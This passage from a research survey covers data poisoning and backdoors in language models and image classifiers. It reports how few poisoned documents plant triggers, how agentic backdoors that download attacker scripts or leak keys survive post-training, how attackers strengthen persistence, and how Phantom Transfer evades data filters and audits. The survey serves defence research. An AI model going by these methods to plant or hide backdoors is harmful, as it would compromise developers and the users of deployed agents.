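Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. In the simplest case, they trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. They then put the patch on digits that had never carried it in training (5, 6, 8 and 9), and the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

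This happens because the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4 in the poisoned pictures, so the classifier could learn to associate the label 7 with either the patch or the digit. Clean pictures show the same digits with their correct labels, so adding them teaches the classifier to associate 7 with the patch.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the planted behaviour never appeared, but with 100,000 similar clean examples added, it appeared in 72% of responses to the trigger. They describe the effect with a simple regression model, in which L is the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

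L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task exactly. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment.

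The benefit also had a limit. When the poison rate was so low that a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data weakened the attack again. Clarke and colleagues used small models and did not test pretraining, but their results show that "clean data" is too broad a category for a general rule. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, so they varied only the unrelated clean data independently. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which uses harmless-looking examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

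### False medical claims

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone needs no trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, an open collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The team generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours, so producing 2,000 is easy. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

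Two thousand articles is eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but only about 2.4 times as many tokens, because the articles were short. The effects are hard to compare because a backdoor mostly either works or doesn't, while false claims shift a model's answers by degrees. When Graf and colleagues planted opinions through comments, their smallest model's preference for the favoured product or company rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. For attacks like these, measuring the effect of a given amount of poison makes more sense than looking for a minimum amount.

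### Preference labels

Published attacks on preference labels needed to poison a much larger share of the data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. The backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, the figure mentioned earlier. They called the training method "surprisingly robust" to their attacks.

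A likely reason is that the labels affect the language model only through the reward model. The results in *Best-of-Venom* fit this explanation, since the paper's attack failed whenever the reward model's preference for poisoned answers was too weak.

Attacks with less ambitious goals may need less poison. *GREAT* (2025) says the earlier attacks, which include biasing a model's answers as well as planting triggers, need to poison between 1% and 5% of the data, or 1,000 to 5,000 labels in a set of 100,000 comparisons. PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets this as meaning that a small increase in poison can change the output disproportionately.

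The 5% figure could be too low or too high. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would use the same prompts in both steps and never check the labels. Both assumptions favour the attacker, so a real attack might need more. But preference data is expensive, so they tried only a limited range of strategies, and a better one might need less. The figure also doesn't show whether success depends on the proportion of poisoned labels or their number. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on post-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the ratio. The same number of poisoned labels might work as well in a dataset ten times larger, but none of these experiments tested that.

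### General damage follows a different rule

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poison rate ε. A model with a single parameter θ shows the basic result. Let its loss (the error that training minimises) be θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. The clean data alone would put θ at 0, and the poison alone would put it at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

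(1 − ε)·θ²/2 + ε·(θ − 1)²/2

The slope of this expression is (1 − ε)θ + ε(θ − 1) = θ − ε. It is zero at θ = ε, so the poison moves the optimum from 0 to ε and raises the clean loss from 0 to ε²/2. This rise is only 0.00005 at a poison rate of 1%, and it quadruples when the rate doubles.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same square law generally holds for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth and training on clean data reaches a true minimum. They developed the theory to explain their earlier experiments, in which they pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different amounts of poison and measured perplexity on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε, but the exponent was not 2 or any other whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

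Part of the reason is that real training stops before it reaches the minimum. If clean training leaves the one-parameter model at θ₀ instead of 0, a shift of ε raises the clean loss by θ₀ε + ε²/2. The first term is proportional to ε, so it is much larger than the second when ε is small.

That still gives whole-number powers. To explain the fractional ones, Halder and colleagues point to the many directions in which a model's weights can move with almost no effect on the loss. Training learns these flat directions slowly, and a little poison can push the weights a long way along them. Suppose that after training time T, the remaining clean error shrinks as T^(−β) while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. The damage then has one part proportional to ε·T^(γ−β) and another proportional to ε²·T^(2γ). They are of similar size when T is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and at that point

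damage ∝ ε^a, with a = 2β/(β + γ)

Since γ is positive, a is below 2. For example, if β is twice γ, a is 4/3, and halving the poison rate cuts the damage by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. Halder and colleagues present this as a plausible mechanism with several assumptions that still need testing, and they warn that the power may change at very low poison rates.

This theory's use of the poison rate doesn't conflict with the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues measured average quality on clean text, not whether a backdoor worked. A backdoor can work with almost no loss of quality on clean text. Even in the one-parameter model, a poison rate of 1% lowers the loss on poisoned data by 0.00995, about 200 times as much as it raises the clean loss. A large model has more freedom because it can learn one response for text with the trigger and another for everything else. Ordinary test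 text almost never contains the trigger, so the backdoor barely changes the average loss. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove a similar result for a very simple classifier, whose accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the poisoned share. They also calculate that an attacker who cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth needs a stronger, more conspicuous trigger. It must be ten times as strong if the classifier can only weigh fixed features of the input, but only about three times as strong if the classifier learns its own features, as modern networks do. This may help explain why attacks can succeed with a small share of poisoned examples, although the strength of a trigger is easier to define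 for an image than for a phrase.

### What a larger test would have to vary

In the 11-trillion-token corpus that the NIST taxonomy gives as an example, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.000004%, about a fortieth of the lowest share Souly and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown that they would still be enough. A test at that scale would have to change several things independently:

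| What to vary | Range tested so far | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, with model size held constant | Fourfold in full pretraining runs, on models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters | Separates dilution from the faster learning of larger models |
| Poison count | 100, 250 and 500 documents | Locates the threshold and shows whether it rises slowly with the amount of data |
| Batch size | Mainly batches with a lot of poison | A single poisoned document has less influence on an update when the batch is larger |
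| Similarity of the clean data to the poison | Fine-tuning of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters | Similar clean data can strengthen a backdoor |
| Learning rate | Sixteenfold in fine-tuning | It changed the number needed from 20 to 90 |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish and language switching in pretraining | Harmful compliance or an agent's actions may take more examples to teach |

The most direct comparison would keep the model and 250 poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean text tenfold, then repeat the larger run with 2,500 poisoned documents to restore the original rate. If the rate matters, the attack should weaken with 250 documents and recover with 2,500, but if only the count matters, adding clean text should not change how well the 250 documents work. Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, and researchers would have to measure the backdoor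 again after post-training, since the pretraining experiments with 250 documents stopped before that stage.

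## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining data helps an attacker only if it survives post-training. The clean examples in post-training normally don't contain the trigger, since only the attacker knows it, so they don't directly teach the model to respond to it differently. But all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so training it on one kind of text can change how it responds to another.

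Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this side effect with an approximation. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to the trigger. One step of clean training at learning rate η changes it as follows:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions of weight change that raise the backdoor loss and the clean loss fastest. Clean training moves the weights against g_c. A step weakens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and has no effect on it if the gradients are perpendicular, which makes the product zero. For example, with η = 0.01 and a product of −2, one step raises the backdoor loss from 0.10 to 0.12. The formula holds only for a small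 step, and post-training takes thousands of steps, during which both gradients change.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models and then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Zhan and colleagues report that a backdoor for writing insecure code survived even reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, and an outside attacker may never have that access.

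*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* tested poison placed in the pretraining data instead. After clean fine-tuning and preference training, some models still answered with gibberish every time the trigger appeared. A backdoor that makes a model reveal its instructions also survived, as did planted false facts and preferences for certain products. The exception was a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which did not consistently make them less safe.

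That exception is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text, and the models may have been too weak to learn the planted behaviour properly, since they had received only 5% of the usual pretraining for their design. Souly and colleagues saw a language-switching backdoor fade slowly under further clean pretraining. They also report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training, but they too used fairly small models.

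### A planted command that survived three stages of clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a command line. This took three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on over 140,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

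The planted action was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same command can do new kinds of damage long after training.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a chat message or a log file. The natural trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which users at that company would supply in ordinary requests.

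Each agent received about 1,000 new prompts containing its trigger and tried each one 32 times. The table shows the results at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries | Single tries that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
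| Natural | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Natural | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The 32-try figure matters because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But it also makes unlikely events look common. In the largest model, the rare trigger worked in 1.8% of single tries. If every prompt had that same chance, 44% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.018)^32) would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

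Preference training and reinforcement learning removed little of the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The average was 30.2% straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so these figures don't measure how much of the original backdoor supervised fine-tuning erased.

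The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models that went through the same training without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the rare trigger was removed from the prompts used to test it, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. General benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

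The comparison between the two triggers is less reliable. The prompts with the natural trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. The prompts with the rare trigger were unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that asked for a download or installation. The type of request may account for part of the natural trigger's much higher success rate. Running the same setup requests with another company's name in the path would show how much of that rate depends on the trigger itself.

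### Stating a rule or showing an example

The results in the table come from documents that state the planted rule in ordinary prose, for example as a passing remark in technical notes. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour with conversations where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These worked far less well, with a 32-try rate in the largest model of 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare one.

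Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding in conversation, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite. They suggest that a stated rule is more like a fact about the world, which the clean conversations never contradict. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the documents also differed in other ways. The rules appeared in 50 styles of writing and the demonstrations in 20. The demonstrations also used different chat formats from the finished agent, because a real attacker would not know which format the developer planned to use.

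The result is a problem for data filtering, because ordinary prose has no chat markers for a filter to detect. But poisoning 0.1% of this corpus would take about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on roughly 385 million pages.

Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. For the rare trigger in the largest model, the 32-try rate was 20.0% with the full number of poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the end to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these levels. With 250 documents, which were enough to make a pretrained model produce gibberish, the command never appeared after post-training in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger they tried.

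### Backdoors in downloaded models

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a software engineering agent. They used models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment, and the planted action was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Before any clean training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts.

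The developer's supervised fine-tuning, 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents solving programming tasks, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, in order of model size. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a harder test, where the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's rate doubled from 6% to 12%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen one, because the increase was only six of 100 prompts.

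Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data for 3,100 more updates lowered its rate only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then trained a copy saved near that point on records the model had never seen, and the rate fell to 2%. This suggests that variety matters more than repetition, but the new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, and the comparison run on the old data was shorter.

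Clean data removed less of the backdoor when it resembled the attacker's data. When the attacker's and the developer's datasets partly overlapped, 49% of attacks on the smallest model and 40% of those on the mid-sized one still worked after supervised fine-tuning.

An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the model further before release to lower the backdoor loss and align its gradient with that of clean training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. The extra training used records of programming tasks that were similar to the developer's data but not taken from it.

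Clean fine-tuning had much less effect in an earlier study. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak users' data, then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded in over 90% of tasks on a customer service benchmark and in all tasks on a web browsing benchmark. The customer service backdoor may have survived because only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, while the rest were mostly general examples of using tools. But that can't explain the browsing result, where the clean examples came from the same dataset the attacker had poisoned. The backdoors may also have been stronger to begin with. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, between 23% and 95% of attacks survived fine-tuning, depending on the backdoor's initial strength.

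Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 customer service tasks without the trigger, rewarding the agent only for completing a task. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent had no occasion to leak data during this training, so the reward could not discourage leaking. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked the data and finished the task would have earned the full reward.

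### A preference that larger models lost

The opinions that Graf and colleagues planted through comments also faded during later instruction tuning on clean data. Each opinion favoured one company or product over a competitor and needed no trigger. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were first trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

They measured the preference using pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how far the poison raised this score above that of a clean model of the same size.

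| Parameters | Poison rate | Rise after pretraining (points) | Rise after instruction tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At both poison rates, the two larger models kept a much smaller share of the preference than the smallest one, but they did not always end up less biased. With 0.001% poison, the largest model learned almost four times as much of the preference in pretraining as the smallest, then lost most of it and ended up about equally biased. The final differences are also small, and Graf and colleagues used only 20 held-out questions for each of the three pairs of companies or products.

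The format of the poison also mattered. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking question and answer, the preference disappeared completely from the largest model after instruction tuning. The unlabelled text still consisted of questions followed by answers, so it was closer to a demonstration than to a stated rule. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that plain prose lasts best.

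### Whether the results on model size conflict

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models keep a smaller share of the behaviour the attacker planted. Both can be true because Hu and colleagues measured how often the behaviour appeared at the end of training, and Graf and colleagues also measured how much of it survived.

| Source | Planted behaviour | Parameters | What it measured | Effect of larger size |
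|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* | Three backdoors and a set of preferences | 604 million to 7 billion | Effect after post-training | More leaking of instructions; no clear pattern otherwise |
| Hu and colleagues | A command after a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | Success after post-training | Higher |
| Zhan and colleagues | A command after a trigger, in a downloaded model | 3 to 30 billion | Success before and after | No consistent direction |
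| Graf and colleagues | A preference with no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Shift in probability before and after | Smaller share kept |

The planted behaviours also differ in how much clean training affects them. Instruction tuning consists largely of answering ordinary questions, and a planted preference shows in those answers. Clean training has less opportunity to change a response to a trigger that never appears in its data. This can't be the whole explanation, since supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' models although the trigger never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

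The 32-try measure exaggerates low success rates, but it did not create the trend Hu and colleagues found, because single-try success also rose with model size. Their additional runs make the trend less certain. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare trigger and an amount of ordinary text suited to each model's size, the 32-try rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The trend may therefore not hold when the number of poisoned documents stays fixed and the training text grows, although each figure comes from a single training run, which is too little to establish a different pattern.

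The findings on planted preferences conflict more directly. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that planted preferences lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of model size. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs from that paper. The amount of poison is unlikely to explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues used all of it on one pair per model, while the earlier models learned dozens. The two teams used different instruction data, which may matter more.

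General research on forgetting gives some support to Hu and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can wipe out up to 80% of a small model's progress in pretraining, and that larger models keep more. But it measures how well a model still predicts ordinary text, and a model could keep its general knowledge while losing one odd preference.

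One experiment could settle most of these questions. Researchers would train two copies of a model at each of several sizes, planting a triggered command in one copy and a preference in the other. Every copy would get the same amount of text, the same number of poisoned documents and the same post-training. The researchers would measure the probability of the planted response before and after post-training, because this measure works even on a model that has not learned a chat format. After post-training, they would also measure how often the attack succeeds on a single try.

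If larger models kept more of the command but less of the preference, the kind of behaviour planted would explain the disagreement. If they kept a smaller share of both but still produced the command more often, the disagreement would come from the different measures used. Further runs could add clean product comparisons to the instruction data to test whether post-training mainly erases planted behaviour that its data covers.

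*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end. Academic teams can't afford to run this experiment at the size of the leading models.

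## Poisoned examples that look harmless

Many of the poisoned examples described so far contain something a careful reader could spot, such as a false label, an odd string of characters or a command that downloads a script. Attackers can also plant a behaviour with examples that each look correct and ordinary. Researchers first showed this with images.

### Correctly labelled images

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who can add pictures to a training set but can't choose their labels. The attacker wants the classifier to misclassify one particular photograph, the target. For example, the attacker might want it to classify a picture of a fish as a dog.

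An image classifier turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer picks a class from them. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog and makes changes too small to notice until its features almost match those of a particular picture of a fish. A person still labels the altered picture a dog. To fit that label, training moves the boundary between the two classes until the altered dog is on the dog side, and the fish often ends up there too.

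The attacker has to know the network and its weights, which is plausible because many developers take a public network and retrain only its final layer. In that setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed one altered picture in a training set of 1,801, and the attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2%. But the test was easy for the attacker, since the final layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures and could fit every label.

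One altered picture was not enough when training adjusted the whole network, because the early layers learned to tell it apart from the target. Shafahi and colleagues then blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different pictures, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. These networks were already partly trained, but *MetaPoison* (2020) later showed that correctly labelled images could also poison networks trained from scratch.

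### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers often pass on skills through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to owls. A student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

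The effect nearly vanished when a Qwen student learned from a GPT-4o teacher, so researchers thought the two models had to share a starting point. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that supports this. A simplified version shows the idea. Let t be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jt, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by s = η JᵀJt, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

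s · t = η |Jt|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The calculation fails if the two models start from different weights, because each then has its own J.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and the effect is less reliable in actual fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal when the instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9%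 before training.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Betley and colleagues showed in two 2025 papers that training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In one, fine-tuning on insecure code made models misbehave broadly. In the other, training on facts about Hitler made a model adopt a Hitler persona. They also planted backdoors using seemingly harmless data, including a dataset about Israeli dishes.

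Such effects can also arise by accident. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names without noticing that the names were archaic, and the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century.

Readers can find the common theme in these datasets if they know to look for it. In *Phantom Transfer*, a language model that was told what to search for flagged every poisoned example in the Hitler and Israeli dishes data, with almost no false alarms. A filter based on unusual word frequencies also caught all the Hitler examples, but none of those about Israeli dishes.

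### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, released in February 2026, adapts subliminal learning so that it works between different models. The researchers prompt a teacher model to be brief and to favour a target person, country or religion, then have it answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They remove every answer that matches a list of about 100 terms related to the target or that a language model judge links to it. The remaining answers look like data for teaching a model to be concise.

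The researchers trained four student models on answers from two teachers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often the students named the target.

| Target | Teacher | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Gemma-3 | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
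| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Ronald Reagan | Gemma-3 | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| Stalin | Gemma-3 | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | Gemma-3 | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

Students trained on clean answers named the target at most 2% of the time. Students trained on poisoned answers named it 51% of the time on average when the teacher was Gemma-3, and 37% when it was GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's answers failed to transfer a preference for Stalin, and the researchers suggest that the model may have refused to play that role.

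The attack's success is hard to predict for a new target. The researchers tried 30 public figures, including Marie Curie and Pablo Picasso, on three sizes of Gemma-3. Even in the largest model, the rate rose by less than 10 percentage points for 19 of the 30.

They also made a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. The reverse pairing worked much less well.

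### Eleven defences and a set of audits

The researchers tested 11 defences that work on the training data, counting a control that deletes examples at random. They tested six of them on all four targets and students, using Gemma-3's answers.

| Defence | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random (control) | 55.7% |
| Remove examples with words that are unusually common compared with ordinary data | 51.6% |
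| The same, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 52.8% |
| Have a language model look for suspicious themes and remove matching examples | 53.3% |
| The same, after telling the model the target and the method | 47.7% |
| Have a language model paraphrase every answer | 35.9% |

The word filters and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples for any target. Attack success averaged 51% without any defence and 55.7% in the control, so differences of a few points are probably noise. Paraphrasing worked better, cutting attack success by about a third compared with the control.

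The judge results are less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to screen every answer three times when they built the datasets. In the defence, it was checking examples it had already passed, so a different judge might find more poisoned examples.

The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four were statistical detectors, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, and the attack's success rate after their use ranged from 30% to 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, which a real defender would not have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the attack's success rate for the other targets was still between 34% and 56%.

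Auditing the finished models worked better in some cases. The researchers asked models with a planted preference for Reagan about their loyalties and favourite things, and had GPT-5 review the answers. GPT-5 flagged something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model, but seldom identified Reagan as the target. For the backdoored models, it flagged between 0% and 80% of tests and never identified the backdoor. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

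An ordinary benchmark might also have raised suspicion. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned versions. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. A developer without a clean version of the data also couldn't make this comparison.

### How much of the data an attacker would need

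Every example in the main datasets was poisoned. To see how much that mattered, the researchers trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of poisoned answers about Catholicism and clean answers. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a fixed trigger.

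The kind of request also mattered. The student named Catholicism more than half the time when the 5,000 poisoned answers were to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, but less than 20% of the time when they were to moderately open requests.

To reach a rate of 40%, an attacker would have to poison 20,800 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Someone planting comments on web pages could not expect to control that share of a developer's fine-tuning data, but a company that sells training data could, as could someone who publishes a popular dataset or tampers with the teacher model. A developer can dilute the poison with clean data, but only if it has enough from a source it trusts.

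The researchers also tested the students straight after fine-tuning, but a real product may be trained further. Later training might weaken the preference, as it did with the opinions that Graf and colleagues planted. The open-weight students used LoRA, so it is not clear whether the attack would work as well when training changes all the weights.

### Keeping only what several teachers agree on

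Narang and colleagues propose a defence for developers who buy data for the same task from several suppliers. All the suppliers' data should teach the intended skill, but any hidden preference is likely to come from only one or a few suppliers. The developer fine-tunes a separate teacher model on each supplier's data, combines the teachers' predictions to write new training answers, and trains a fresh student model on those answers.

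In the simplest version, the score for each possible next token v is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

score(v) = min(p₁(v), p₂(v), …, pₘ(v))

If one teacher gives "eagle" a probability of 60% and another gives it 2%, its score is 2%. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. A second version starts from the original model's probabilities and changes a probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction.

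Narang and colleagues tested the second version on two teachers that had both learned to end answers with a joke. One had also learned a preference for pandas from number sequences, and the other a preference for eagles. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals rose by a total of only 0.55 percentage points.

The method also worked when three of four teachers had learned to give harmful medical advice, because the fourth disagreed. But requiring every teacher to agree can remove a useful skill that one supplier left out. When Narang and colleagues required only three of the four to agree, the harmful advice came back in 36 of 80 answers.

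This is a promising defense against Phantom Transfer, but Narang and colleagues did not test it on that attack. It would probably fail if several suppliers generated their data with the same compromised teacher, or if one attacker posed as several suppliers. Different teachers can also have the same preference. *Phantom Transfer* reports that GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 22% to 44% of answers after training on an equal mix of poisoned answers from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1.

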